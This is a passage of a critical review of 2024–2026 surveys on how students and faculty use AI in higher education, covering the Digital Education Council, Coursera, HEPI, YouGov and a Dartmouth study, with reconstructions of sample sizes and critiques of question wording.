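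The 2026 report follows three smaller surveys. The Digital Education Council's *What Students Want* (2024) found that 86% of the students surveyed in 16 countries used AI. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2024) reports that the Council received 3,839 responses. The Council's *Global AI Faculty Survey 2025* (2025) covered 1,681 faculty at 52 institutions in 28 countries. The Council then surveyed Latin American students and faculty in September and October 2025.

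The Digital Education Council reports that its 2026 survey included 27,284 students and 18,114 faculty. The questions about students' use of AI in learning and faculty's use of it in teaching both count past as well as present use.

The earlier surveys show how much this wording matters. In 2024, 86% of students used AI in their studies, but only 54% used it at least weekly and 24% daily. Yet the Council described the 86% as "regularly using AI". TecScience, a magazine of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, reported that 92% of students in Latin America use AI and 67% use it at least weekly. It also applied the word "regularly" to the 92%.

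### Use by region

The Digital Education Council divides the world into four regions. All the figures below are for 2026 except those in the third column.

| Region | Students who use AI | Faculty who used AI in 2025 | Faculty who use AI | Faculty who expect to use AI in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 92% | 72% | 79% | 94% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 85% | 62% | 78% | 89% |
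| Asia-Pacific | 78% | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| US and Canada | 65% | 51% | 54% | 67% |
| All respondents | 88% | 61% | 77% | not published |

The Council concludes that fewer faculty than students use AI. This is true overall and in three regions, but in Asia-Pacific more faculty than students use it.

The overall rise in faculty use, from 61% to 77%, is also misleading. It is 16 percentage points, the same as the rise in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which was the largest of any region. If each region's share of the sample had stayed the same, the total could have risen that much only if nearly all respondents worked in that region. Weighting the four regions equally gives a rise of about 9 points, from 64% to 73%. Most of the other 7 points probably come from a change in who answered, because the 2026 total seems to include thousands of Latin American faculty.

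The Digital Education Council's *AI Adoption Is Nearly Universal Among Students, But Confidence Is Not* (2026) describes the 92% of Latin American students who use AI as an increase from 86% in 2024. But the 86% came from students in 16 countries around the world, so the difference may only mean that Latin American students use AI more than students elsewhere.

### Where the 88% comes from

The plain mean of the four student regions is 80%:

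(92 + 85 + 78 + 65) / 4 = 80

An overall figure of 88% is possible only if a large share of the sample was Latin American. If every other student had been in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, where use is 85%, Latin America would have needed to supply about 43% of the sample to bring the average to 88%. Its actual share must be higher, because use is lower still in the other two regions.

*Estudio DEC sobre la Inteligencia Artificial en la Educación Superior* (Benavides Lara, Escalante Rivas and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers to the Latin American survey from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). It gives the regional total as 22,941 students and 7,319 faculty. The Council's global report has the same Latin American results, 92% of students and 79% of faculty, as the Digital Education Council's *92% of Students and 79% of Faculty Actively Engaging with AI* (2026),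 so the global report very probably reuses the regional survey's answers.

The global total of 27,284 students can't include all 22,941 from Latin America. If it did, they would make up 84% of it, and only 4,343 students would come from the rest of the world. Under several charts, the Digital Education Council says that only the 8,422 students who use AI answered. Latin America alone had about 21,100 such students, so these charts must leave the region out. The survey must therefore have included at least 8,422 students from the rest of the world, which is more than 4,343.

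The numbers fit if the Council swapped students and faculty when it counted the respondents outside Latin America. Subtracting the Latin American faculty from the printed total of 18,114 leaves 10,795 people. If these were students and the other 4,343 were faculty, the sample looks like this:

| | Students | Students who use AI | Faculty | Faculty who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 22,941 | about 21,106 (92%) | 7,319 | about 5,782 (79%) |
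| Rest of the world | 10,795 | 8,422 (78%) | 4,343 | 3,174 (73%) |
| Total | 33,736 | about 29,528 (88%) | 11,662 | about 8,956 (77%) |

The Council printed 8,422 and 3,174 as numbers of respondents. The totals reproduce its 88% and 77%, and 8,956 is the number of faculty it gives under its chart of what they use AI for. On a question about universities' approach to AI, the Council says that 3,862 faculty described some approach, which is 89% of 4,343, and that the other 11% said their institution had little or none. Adding all 7,319 Latin American faculty to the 3,862 gives 11,181, which also matches the number printed under two other charts.

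This is an inference, because the Council has not published regional counts, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. On these numbers, Latin America supplied 68% of the students, so the pooled average of 88% mostly describes that region. In the other three regions combined, 78% of students use AI.

Neither the 88% nor the plain mean of 80% is an estimate for the world's students. A worldwide estimate would need to weight each region by its number of students, and Asia-Pacific, which includes China and India, would then count for much more than it does here. The Council reports no weighting or response rates.

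The same reconstruction explains a discrepancy in the chart of faculty use by years of teaching experience. The shares range from 69%, for people with more than 25 years, to 77%, for those with 20 to 25. The Council gives the overall share as 77%, but six groups can't average 77% when five are below it and none is above. They can average 73%, the share outside Latin America. The Digital Education Council's *Resistance to AI* (2026) gives a range of 75% to 82% for Latin American faculty, which also suggests that the global chart leaves them out.

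The Council's main point about experience survives. Long-serving faculty use AI almost as much as newer colleagues, both in Latin America and elsewhere.

### Who answered in Latin America

The Latin American survey reached 29 institutions in ten countries, 15 of them in Mexico. Benavides Lara and colleagues state that its sample was not random. The Digital Education Council says two university networks, one devoted to educational innovation, helped distribute it. Faculty in such a network are probably more interested in new teaching tools than other faculty are.

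The survey's "university students" include about 2,900 pupils at upper-secondary schools run by UNAM, or 9% of the reconstructed global sample. They made up 53.3% of the 5,509 students who answered at UNAM, and 32.1% of those 5,509 were under 16. The questionnaire had no option for their level, so they appear under "other" programmes. If they use AI at the Latin American rate, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of AI use by only about half a point. Including them may distort the results on topics such as careers more, since a 15-year-old and a final-year engineering student have very different reasons to think about work.

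UNAM's faculty sample differs from its staff too. Full-time faculty made up 44.9% of respondents, but career academics and researchers are 24.6% of the university's teaching staff. Two-thirds of the UNAM faculty surveyed said they had used AI in their teaching, compared with 79% for Latin America. In an earlier UNAM study, from October 2024, over 80% of the staff surveyed reported using AI. The two studies probably asked different questions of different people, and some faculty probably use AI for their work but not for teaching. This is more likely than a fall in use within a year.

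### What students use it for

The Digital Education Council let students choose as many purposes as they liked. Its percentages cover only the 8,422 AI users outside Latin America. The last column shows them as shares of all students in those regions, assuming 78% use AI.

| Purpose | Share of users | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 58% | 45% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 54% | 42% |
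| Refining written work | 49% | 38% |
| Learning new concepts | 45% | 35% |
| Drafting work | 43% | 34% |
| Summarising documents | 43% | 34% |

There is no single purpose for which a majority of all students use AI. Drafting is the purpose closest to use in assessed work, but some of these drafts may never be marked.

The Council also asked users what had changed in how they learn or work. Most (61%) said they spend less time on repetitive tasks and focus more on thinking through ideas, and 31% said they attempt more challenging work than before. But 21% said they find it harder to work through problems without AI, 20% said they depend on it to produce better work, and 19% said they notice that they retain less. Only 15% had noticed no real change.

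The 61% is weaker evidence of better thinking than it appears, because the statement also claims that AI saves time. A student who saves an hour on formatting references and spends it watching television might still choose it, since the survey offers no other statement about saving time. Students may also notice dependence more easily than forgetting. A student who gets stuck without a chatbot knows it at once, but one who has retained less may not find out until an exam, if ever.

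The same student can experience both gains and losses. The six answers add up to 167%, so many students chose more than one. The Council doesn't publish the combinations, so it's impossible to tell whether the 19% who retain less are mostly students who also think more about ideas, or a separate group that AI has only made worse off.

Overall, 45% of users called AI very helpful or game-changing for their studies, 43% somewhat helpful and 6% mostly negative. However, 66% of students worry that it could make learning too shallow and discourage critical thinking and creativity. Among faculty, 73% agree that students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills. Lecturers could agree with this statement even if they had seen only a few students do so, because it doesn't specify how many.

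Much of this use seems to happen on students' own initiative. In the survey, 43% of students said none of their courses integrate AI, 42% said a few do and 15% said many do. Among students who had encountered AI in a course, a third said it enhanced or transformed their learning, while 24% found it mostly a novelty.

Faculty use AI mainly for preparation. 77% of faculty use AI in their teaching, and 77% of those create teaching materials with it, or about 59% of all faculty surveyed.

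### Unclear rules and doubts about instructors

The College Fix reported the Council's finding that 57% of students lack clear guidance on AI in assessments. That figure combines the 30% who said instructors explain the rules for "some" of their assessments with the 27% who said "few" or "none". The other 43% said instructors explain the rules for many or most assessments. So just over a quarter of students rarely or never get an explanation, which is a serious problem but a smaller one than the 57% figure suggests.

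Only 29% of students agreed that their instructors are well equipped to guide them on AI, while 31% were neutral and 39% disagreed. The Council counts both the neutral students and those who disagreed as unconvinced. In the US and Canada, 17% agreed.

Faculty have a similar opinion of themselves. Although 64% have taken AI training at their institution, only 26% feel confident that their teaching develops the AI skills students need, and 40% do not. Only 24% of students have had AI training, and 47% don't know of any on offer.

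The Digital Education Council also published what it calls an AI literacy assessment, in which students and faculty typically reach level 1 or 2 out of 3. Respondents rated themselves rather than taking a test, by choosing the statement that described them best, such as having a basic understanding of AI or being able to use various tools effectively. The Council concludes from this that students outpace faculty in understanding AI, but students may just be more confident, or faculty more aware of what they don't know.

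### The supposed support for a ban

The Digital Education Council gives two different figures for the share of students in the US and Canada who would support universities banning AI. The heading of one page in its report puts the share at more than half, but elsewhere in the report and in its web summary, the Council puts it at 43%.

Respondents rated their agreement with the statement, "I would be disappointed if AI is prohibited in my institution." In the US and Canada, 43% strongly disagreed and 12% disagreed (55% in total), 11% were neutral and 33% agreed. Across all regions, 23% in total disagreed.

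Responses to this statement don't reliably show whether students support a ban. A student who never uses AI might not be disappointed to lose it but still think others should be free to use it. Another might disagree with the statement because they expect that nobody would enforce a ban, so it would change nothing. A student who agrees might be sorry to lose a convenient tool but still think the ban is right.

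In the US and Canada, 35% of students don't use AI in their learning, and 55% wouldn't be disappointed by a ban. Even if all the non-users are among that 55%, the other 20% of students must use AI and not mind losing it, assuming that the same students answered both questions. That is at least about three in ten of the region's users.

Some of these users may want a ban. In the US and Canada, 73% of students worry that classmates might misuse AI and gain an unfair advantage, compared with 60% overall. A student who uses AI mainly to keep up with classmates could benefit from a rule that stopped everyone from using it. To find out how many want a ban, the Council would have to ask students directly whether their university should prohibit AI, and for which kinds of work.

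### Why North America might be different

The 35-country total doesn't show how far the US and Canada fall below other regions. Their students are 13 percentage points below those in the next-lowest region, and their faculty are 24 points below. Only 26% of their faculty feel excited about AI in teaching, and 55% see a serious risk to human intellectual development.

Among North American faculty, AI use rose from 51% to 54%, while the share who expect to use AI in their teaching in future fell from 76% to 67%. *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*, from the Center for Teaching Excellence at the University of Kansas, which took part in the survey, states that the number of North American faculty engaging with generative AI has declined, but only expected use fell.

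The rise could easily be due to chance. Judging by the faculty percentages, between a fifth and a third of respondents outside Latin America were from the US and Canada, or roughly 900 to 1,400 people. With random samples of 1,000 in both years, the margin of error on a change would be about 4 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the 2025 survey had 1,681 respondents worldwide, but a fall of 9 points is probably still too large to be due to chance alone. But a different mix of universities in the two years could have caused the fall.

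The KU Center for Teaching Excellence offers several explanations for the reluctance, and the survey's own results help to judge some of them:

- **Low trust.** In a Pew poll, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 31% trust the federal government to regulate it responsibly. This fits the regional pattern, but it concerns the general public, and nobody has linked individual students' trust to their AI use in the Council's data.
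- **Economic insecurity.** More than 150 American colleges have closed or merged since 2016, and people who lose their jobs can also lose their health insurance. Yet 65% of faculty in the US and Canada don't see AI as a threat to their job, against 53% overall. Asia-Pacific faculty use AI the most and worry about their jobs the most.
- **Little direction from universities.** In the US and Canada, 24% of faculty say their institution gives little or no direction on AI, compared with 11% overall. This probably contributes, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if none of that 24% used AI and the other 76% used it at the European, Middle Eastern and African rate of 78%, the regional figure would be 59%, still above the actual 54%.

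The centre also says that many faculty think technology companies built AI by misusing other people's intellectual property. More training or guidance from universities would not remove that objection.

The Council's leaders, Di Lullo and Daniel Bielik, see the problem as one of university leadership. They argue that students want clarity and faculty need direction. The figures on rules give this argument some support, but it also benefits the Council, which advises university leaders. It barely considers the possibility that some faculty understand AI well and still don't want it in their classes.

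A simpler reason may be that fewer students in the US and Canada expect to need AI. There, 48% disagree that AI skills will be essential in their field by the time they graduate. Agreement varies by subject, from 60% among business and economics students to 18% in the humanities and social sciences. The Council doesn't publish each region's mix of subjects, so part of the regional gap could come from having more humanities students in the North American sample.

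Some of the gap may also come from students who use AI but don't admit it. In the US and Canada, 38% of students say that none of their assessments allow, encourage or require AI, compared with 24% overall. Where more teachers forbid AI, more of the students who use it have a reason to say they don't.

### Coursera's much higher figure

Coursera, the online course company, found almost no gap in AI use between the United States and the four other countries it surveyed: Britain, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Its *AI in Higher Education* (2026) found that 97% of students use AI and that fewer than 5% of students and educators in each country do not. The research company Censuswide carried out the online survey for Coursera between 15 and 23 October 2025 and collected 4,261 responses, according to FE News, an average of about 850 per country from students and educators combined.

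Coursera's figures for Mexico agree fairly well with the Council's survey of Latin America, which took place at about the same time. Many of the students in that survey were at Mexican institutions, and 92% of all the students used AI. The two sources disagree about the United States. Coursera's figures imply that fewer than 5% of respondents there don't use AI, while the Council found that 35% of students and 46% of faculty in the US and Canada don't.

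The faculty results are the hardest to reconcile. Coursera calls American educators the most consistent adopters in its survey, with 75% using AI "often" or "always" in their work. In the Council's survey, only 54% of faculty in the US and Canada had used AI in their teaching at all.

The surveys' different questions explain part of the gap. Coursera asked about work, which includes emails, time management and tracking attendance, while the Council asked about teaching. Coursera also notes that AI is now part of search engines, browsers and office software, so some of its respondents may have counted features that the Council's respondents ignored. At UNAM, studies with different questions produced figures about 15 percentage points apart. A difference of that size would raise the Council's figure for those who use AI at all from 54% to about 70%, still below the 75% in Coursera's survey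 who use it often or always. The two surveys must also have reached different kinds of people, and Coursera's respondents may have been unusually keen on technology.

Coursera emphasises that AI supplements traditional study, citing the 63% of students who use it for less than half of their tasks. But 87% use it for more than a quarter of their tasks, which could also support a different conclusion. Students estimated these shares themselves, and a task "completed with AI" could be an essay the software wrote or one in which it only corrected the punctuation.

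In Coursera's survey, 24% of students admit to submitting AI-generated work without disclosing it, and others probably did so without admitting it. This figure is closer to measuring AI use in assessed work than the survey's others. The survey also reports that 80% of students say AI has improved their grades, but it includes no record of those grades.

*Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that four in five US students use AI for schoolwork. That share is about halfway between the Council's 65% and Coursera's 95%.

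## United Kingdom: three yearly surveys of undergraduates

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has surveyed undergraduates about AI three times, with sponsorship from Kortext, a company that sells study software. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of students use AI in some way and 94% have used it to help with assessed work. Other British surveys found that around 70% of students use AI for their studies.

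### Who answered

The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the third edition. A year earlier, it had questioned 1,041 for the second, reported in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025). For the first edition, *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) used a poll of about 1,250 undergraduates that UCAS, the British university admissions service, ran in November 2023.

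Stephenson and Armstrong don't explain where Savanta found the students or how many declined. Polling companies usually use online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, so this is probably an open sample. HEPI weighted the answers by gender, type of university and year of study, among other things. Weighting can't correct for panel members being more comfortable with software than their classmates, and HEPI's margin of error of 3 points doesn't account for it either.

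### The three editions side by side

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Put AI text into assessed work after editing it themselves | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Generated text with AI and edited it with a digital tool | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

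In the summary of the 2025 edition, Freeman gave 18% as the share of students who had put AI text directly into their work. That figure belongs to the row above, which covers text edited with a digital tool. Comparing it with the 12% for 2026 makes the share appear to have fallen, although it rose.

The first row includes AI used for jobs and hobbies as well as study, and the examples that students saw included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. The second row covers only assessed work, but it still counts a student who asked a chatbot to explain a concept before writing an essay. Students could tick several answers, so the share who used AI-written text in 2026 could be from 25%, if the same students ticked all three answers about it, to 54%, if no student ticked more than one.

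HEPI changed its questions between the first two editions, so changes in students' habits may not fully explain the difference in results. In 2024 it asked what students had used AI for since beginning their studies, and in 2025 it asked only about "this academic year". The shorter period should have lowered the result, but HEPI also added uses to the list, such as generating images and summarising textbooks, which should have raised it. In the question about assessed work, it widened the definition of generative AI from tools that produce text to include those that produce images and other content.

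AI use still grew. The share of students who used AI for "generating text e.g. ChatGPT", which HEPI described in the same words both times, rose from 30% to 64%, and the share who had asked AI to explain concepts for assessed work rose from 36% to 58%. It is not known how much of the jump from 66% to 92% came from the new questions and the new pollster.

The 2025 and 2026 editions are easier to compare, since the pollster, the month and the period were the same. But in 2026 HEPI added two answers to the question about assessed work: searching the internet with AI, which 36% ticked, and making visual aids, audio or other media, which 13% ticked. A student who used AI only for search would probably have ticked "none of the above" in 2025 but would count as a user in 2026. None of the seven uses on both lists rose by more than four points, although the total rose by six. HEPI could check how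 much the new answers contributed by recalculating the 2026 total without them.

### Tasks, and what students consider acceptable

| Use of generative AI for assessed work, 2026 | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
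| Generating text that they then edit | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

In 2025, 8% of students had put AI text directly into assessed work (the last row), but only 6% considered it acceptable. A year later, 15% considered it acceptable. Students haven't become more permissive in general. The share who accept using AI to explain concepts fell from 63% to 58%. Stephenson and Armstrong discuss how closely use and approval match on average, but not this shift.

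A series near 100% is little use for tracking such changes. The figure in the first row of the earlier table can rise by only five more points, and it would stay at 95% even if every user doubled their time with AI. The slowdown from a 26-point rise to a three-point rise therefore doesn't show that students' reliance on AI is levelling off.

Direct use of AI text could still grow a lot, as could two kinds of use that HEPI first asked about in 2026. The first is the use of AI relative to traditional sources such as textbooks and lecture notes. More students lean towards AI (37%) than towards traditional sources (34%), and 29% use both equally. Only 8% mostly use AI and rarely anything else, while 13% rarely use AI. The second is the use of AI to find or understand traditional sources, which 18% of students do daily and another 53% weekly. HEPI will need to repeat the questions to show a trend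 in either.

### Reasons for and against

The most common reasons for using AI are to improve the quality of work (47%), to save time (45%, down from 51%) and to get instant support (38%). Among students without paid work, 12% have no interest in AI tools, twice the share among all students.

Fear of being accused of cheating is still the most common deterrent, but the share of students citing it fell from 53% to 42% in a year. Concern about false results fell further, from 51% to 35%, perhaps because the software had improved. The environmental impact of AI now deters 23%, up from 15%. Fewer students cite saving time as a reason to use AI, which Stephenson and Armstrong suggest could mean students are growing more sceptical of its benefits. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fall in concern about its errors over the same period.

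### Subject, sex and social background

Arts and humanities students answered differently from other students on every question that Stephenson and Armstrong break down by subject.

| Share who agree, 2026 | Arts and humanities | Social sciences | Health | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI content would get a good grade in my subject | 25% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| I had used AI at school before university | 41% | 49% | 48% | 59% |
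| Using AI effectively is essential to thrive today | 59% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Teaching staff help me develop AI skills for my career | 26% | 50% | 44% | 53% |

On the third question, Stephenson and Armstrong write that 21% of arts and humanities students agree. Their chart shows that 21% disagree, and that most arts and humanities students think AI skills are essential. They also conclude that arts and humanities students differ in their use of AI, but their breakdowns by subject cover only opinions, support and use at school.

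The evidence on differences between men and women is also weaker than their conclusions suggest. They write that men still use AI more often and that the gap has narrowed, but their only figures by sex cover AI use at school, where men's lead fell from 14 points to 12. Chance could easily produce a change that small. The earlier editions are more informative. In the first, Freeman found that 57% of men and 49% of women had used generative AI for assessed work.

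The second edition suggests a reason. Freeman found that fear of being accused of cheating put off 59% of women, compared with 45% of men. Another 'deterrent was that their university discouraged or banned AI, which put off 36% of women and 26% of men, a difference that may reflect the courses they take. Some of women's caution could therefore be a sensible response to stricter rules.

Students from households whose main earner has a managerial or professional job are more likely to use some AI tools than those whose main earner does manual work or is unemployed. The gap is 59% to 51% for generating text and 20% to 13% for writing code. ChatGPT has a free version, so cost can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing, because in 2024 Freeman grouped students differently, by the share of young people in their home area who go to university. In the areas with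 the highest share, 58% of students had used AI for assessed work, compared with 51% in the areas with the lowest.

Ethnicity may matter more than either. In 2024, 66% of Asian students had used generative AI for assessed work, compared with 52% of Black students and 48% of White students. Stephenson and Armstrong don't discuss ethnicity, but *Black and Asian students use AI most carefully*, an article on the British higher-education website Wonkhe, examines it using HEPI's data tables. In those tables, 51% of Black students lean towards AI over traditional sources, compared with 33% of White students. Subject of study explains only a fraction of that 18-point gap, social background almost none, and living in London perhaps three points. The sample of 1,054 probably includes few Black students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

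Black students often say they use AI for instant answers and help outside study hours, and Wonkhe suggests that they turn to it because other support falls short. Wonkhe also argues from its own survey that the heaviest users are the most careful. When deciding how to use AI on an assignment, 94% of the Black students who answered considered the guidelines, compared with 36% of White students. This comparison may be misleading if a larger share of the White students never use AI, because those students have no such decision to make.

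### Deeper learning or a crutch

In HEPI's press release for *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) say that AI frees up time for deeper learning for some students but risks becoming a crutch for others. One student they cite wrote that AI summaries and outlines save hours of tedious work and leave time for critical analysis. Another wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all."

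The figures they place alongside the contrast measure students' experience, not how deeply they learned. 49% of students said AI had made their student experience better, 16% said worse and 35% saw no significant effect. Some of the 49% said AI had helped them understand difficult concepts, while others were glad of more time for friends and hobbies. Some of the 16% complained of harder assessments or feared a false accusation of cheating, neither of which shows that students use AI as a crutch.

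Two less prominent answers compare learning with and without AI more directly. When asked what makes them more likely to use AI, 19% of students chose "I learn more if I use AI than if I don't". When asked what makes them less likely to use it, 20% chose the opposite, that they will learn more without it. Most students may have chosen neither. The shares were similar in 2025, at 20% and 18%, so there's little sign that opinion is shifting.

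Paul Vincent Smith criticised the contrast in a comment under the press release, saying a colleague thought the first student's remark was just a fancy version of the second. Stephenson called this "a good challenge" but did not answer it. The objection is strong because many courses are meant to teach students to summarise difficult texts, so a student who leaves this to AI may be skipping the learning that the saved time was supposed to allow. Another reader, Jonathan Alltimes, pointed out that the 49% reflects what students believe about AI, which may not be true.

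Stephenson and Armstrong describe one study that measured performance. Researchers in Britain, the Netherlands, Brazil and Canada gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose, with or without AI support and with or without feedback from lecturers. Students who had both AI and feedback did best. Those who had only AI scored lowest and were the most confident. Stephenson and Armstrong give neither the scores nor the number of students, so the size of the effect isn't clear. But the result is a good reason to distrust students' judgement of whether AI improves their work.

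### Rules, training and tools

The share of students who feel that their university encourages them to use AI rose from 28% to 36% in a year, while another 36% disagree. In the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, the share rose from 26% to 39%. Most students (65%, up from 56%) say the way they are assessed has changed a lot in response to AI.

In Freeman's 2025 survey, 80% of students said their university had a clear policy on AI in assessments, up from 63% a year earlier. Yet EdCentral's *New HEPI Policy Note ‘What UK university AI policies actually do’* reports that two in five British universities have no AI policy that outsiders can easily find online. Both could be true, since universities can publish rules on internal pages or explain them in class. A clear policy can also be a simple ban. One student told Freeman, "All we've been told is not to use it."

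While 68% of students think it is essential to be able to use AI effectively, only 48% say teaching staff help them develop AI skills for their careers. YouGov asked a looser question in a survey for Studiosity (2026), a company that sells study support, and found that 66% of students had received training, policies or guidance on the ethical use of AI. That figure could include students who had only been sent a policy.

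The supply of tools has grown fastest. The share of students who said their university provided AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 38% in 2026, while 50% think universities should provide them. The 38% may be too high, because students most often named ChatGPT, and some may have meant only that they are allowed to use the free version.

Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities:

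- train all new students in AI and teach AI skills within each subject
- publish guidance for each assessment, and set some assessments without AI and others that require it
- give students any AI tools that their courses need
- give staff training and the time to use it.

The report also calls for research into the 15% of students who use AI for company or advice, or to tackle loneliness. In the survey, 21% of students said AI makes them feel less lonely, and 20% said it makes them feel more lonely.

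In HEPI's survey, 33% of students disagreed that they had used AI at school. The case for training new students rests partly on reading this as a third of students arriving without experience of AI, but some of them may have used it at home. HEPI also surveyed students in every year of study, and those who started university in autumn 2023 had only about seven months at school after ChatGPT came out. This year's new students have therefore probably used AI more than the 33% suggests.

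Better guidance may not be enough. In *Trained to stop learning*, Dickinson and Marshall (2026) argue from Wonkhe's research with students that assessment design, rather than AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or just to produce work. If they are right, HEPI's most useful recommendation is to separate assessments that exclude AI from those that require it. The recommendation to supply tools would benefit Kortext, as a reader of Wonkhe hinted. HEPI stated in 2024 that it kept full editorial control (Freeman, *New HEPI Policy Note finds more than half of students have used*).

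### Why other British surveys find fewer users

A more serious problem with the 95% figure is that other polls have found lower ones. YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI* found that 66% of undergraduates ever use AI for their degree and 74% use it for any purpose. It polled 1,027 British students in June and July 2025, about halfway between HEPI's last two surveys. A later YouGov poll for Studiosity found that 71% used AI, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). In a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, almost a third said they don't use AI in their studies, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026).

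The form of the question probably explains part of the gap. HEPI shows students a list of uses with examples, which can remind them of things they wouldn't have thought of as AI. A student who uses Grammarly to correct essays might say no to a general question about AI but tick "enhancing and editing your writing".

YouGov's 2025 poll also left out international students, but that can't explain much of the difference between the two surveys. Even if a fifth of HEPI's respondents came from abroad and all of them used AI, and the rest used it at YouGov's rate of 66%, HEPI's total would be only 73%.

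The figures for frequency suggest that the samples differ too. Only 33% of YouGov's students used AI for their degree at least weekly, whereas 71% of HEPI's use it at least weekly just to find or understand traditional sources. A list of examples might remind students of an occasional use, but they are less likely to forget something they do every week. Growth in use between the two polls could explain some of the difference, but the 71% in the Studiosity poll makes it unlikely to explain most of the gap in overall use.

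The surveys are much closer on AI-written work. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025) reports that, of the students in YouGov's 2025 poll who use AI for their degree, 23% had used it to create material that formed part of graded work. That is about 15% of all students, compared with the 12% in HEPI's latest edition who had included AI text directly. The comparison is rough because YouGov's figure may include AI text that students edited first, which 25% of HEPI's respondents had used. HEPI could test how much of the larger gap comes from the wording by asking half of its next sample YouGov's general question and giving the other half its own list.

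## United States: what undergraduates say of themselves and of their peers

The results of American surveys vary as widely as those of British ones. In one survey, reported in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) asked students about their classmates as well as themselves. The students described far more misuse of AI among their peers than they admitted to. Bruce Sacerdote is an economist and Mason Parris-Bacon a research specialist at Dartmouth College, a selective private college in New Hampshire. Dartmouth paid for the survey and plans to repeat it every year.

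### Who answered

The two researchers surveyed three groups between June and September 2026. The polling company College Pulse questioned 1,003 members of its panel of students at four-year colleges across the country. Dartmouth emailed its own undergraduates, offering a $20 gift card, and 1,201 replied. It also surveyed 332 people who were about to start there. As future Dartmouth students, they don't represent American school leavers, although the paper's abstract calls them "graduating high school seniors".

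Dartmouth (2026) reports that about 25% of its undergraduates responded. The gift card probably brought in some students with no particular interest in AI. Women made up 56% of respondents but 50% of the college, and international students made up 26% of respondents but 13% of the college. The researchers did not weight the answers to correct for these imbalances.

The national answers were weighted to match American college students, but the panel is an open sample. It also leaves out two-year colleges. That omission probably has little effect on the estimates of AI use, because Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found similar rates among students taking associate degrees, which normally last two years, and those taking bachelor's degrees.

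### Sorting the tasks

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon divide uses of AI into those that are likely to help learning and those that are likely to harm it. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these figures for the national sample:

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do | Likely effect, according to the researchers |
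|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | Helpful |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% | Harmful |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | Helpful |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | Harmful |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% | Harmful |
| Copying and pasting AI text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% | Harmful |

Summarising could go in either category. A student who reads a one-page summary instead of a 40-page chapter gets no practice in following a long argument. Another might read the chapter first and use the summary to check that she caught the main points, or use summaries of ten articles to choose which to read in full. All of these students would answer yes, so the 39% includes harmless uses.

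The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports that, of the students who use AI to summarise, 71% summarise assigned readings and study materials and 37% summarise their own writing. Asking whether they also read the original would better distinguish the harmful cases.

Outlines are just as hard to classify. They can help a student organise her own ideas or supply the ideas for her. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon count them as helpful, but in Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge*, 52% of the American faculty surveyed consider it cheating to write a paper from a detailed AI outline.

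Reyes (2025) divides uses of AI differently in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a survey of another selective American college. He separates uses that augment learning, such as explanations and feedback, from those that automate a task, such as generating an essay, and finds that students mostly use AI to augment learning. This division describes who does the work and leaves the effect on learning open, which is safer when researchers have only students' answers as evidence.

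The questions in the last two rows of the table avoid the problem by including the harm in their wording. But the 11% for problem sets doesn't measure how many students get their answers from AI, because a student who gets an answer from AI and then studies it can honestly say no. The wording also makes it more embarrassing to say yes.

### How 8% and 50% can both be true

Suppose 25 students live in a hall and two of them paste AI text into their essays. Six other students know about the first, and a different six know about the second. If everyone answers honestly, 2 of the 25 (8%) say they do it and 12 (48%) say that a peer does. The two figures count different people, so they don't conflict.

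Now suppose that five of the 25 students (20%) paste AI text, but three of them deny it. The survey still finds that 8% say they do it. If 12 students know about at least one of the five, it still finds that 48% know someone who does. A surveyor can't tell from the answers alone which hall this is.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that some students undoubtedly cheat but report only other students' cheating, and that students may also overestimate how often their peers cheat. They can't rule out that respondents described the worst behaviour they had seen among many peers instead of typical behaviour. But they point out that students' answers about themselves and their peers match well for some other uses, such as explaining concepts.

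A short calculation shows how much this objection is worth. If a share p of students do something, and each student knows the habits of k randomly chosen peers, the share who know at least one person who does it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

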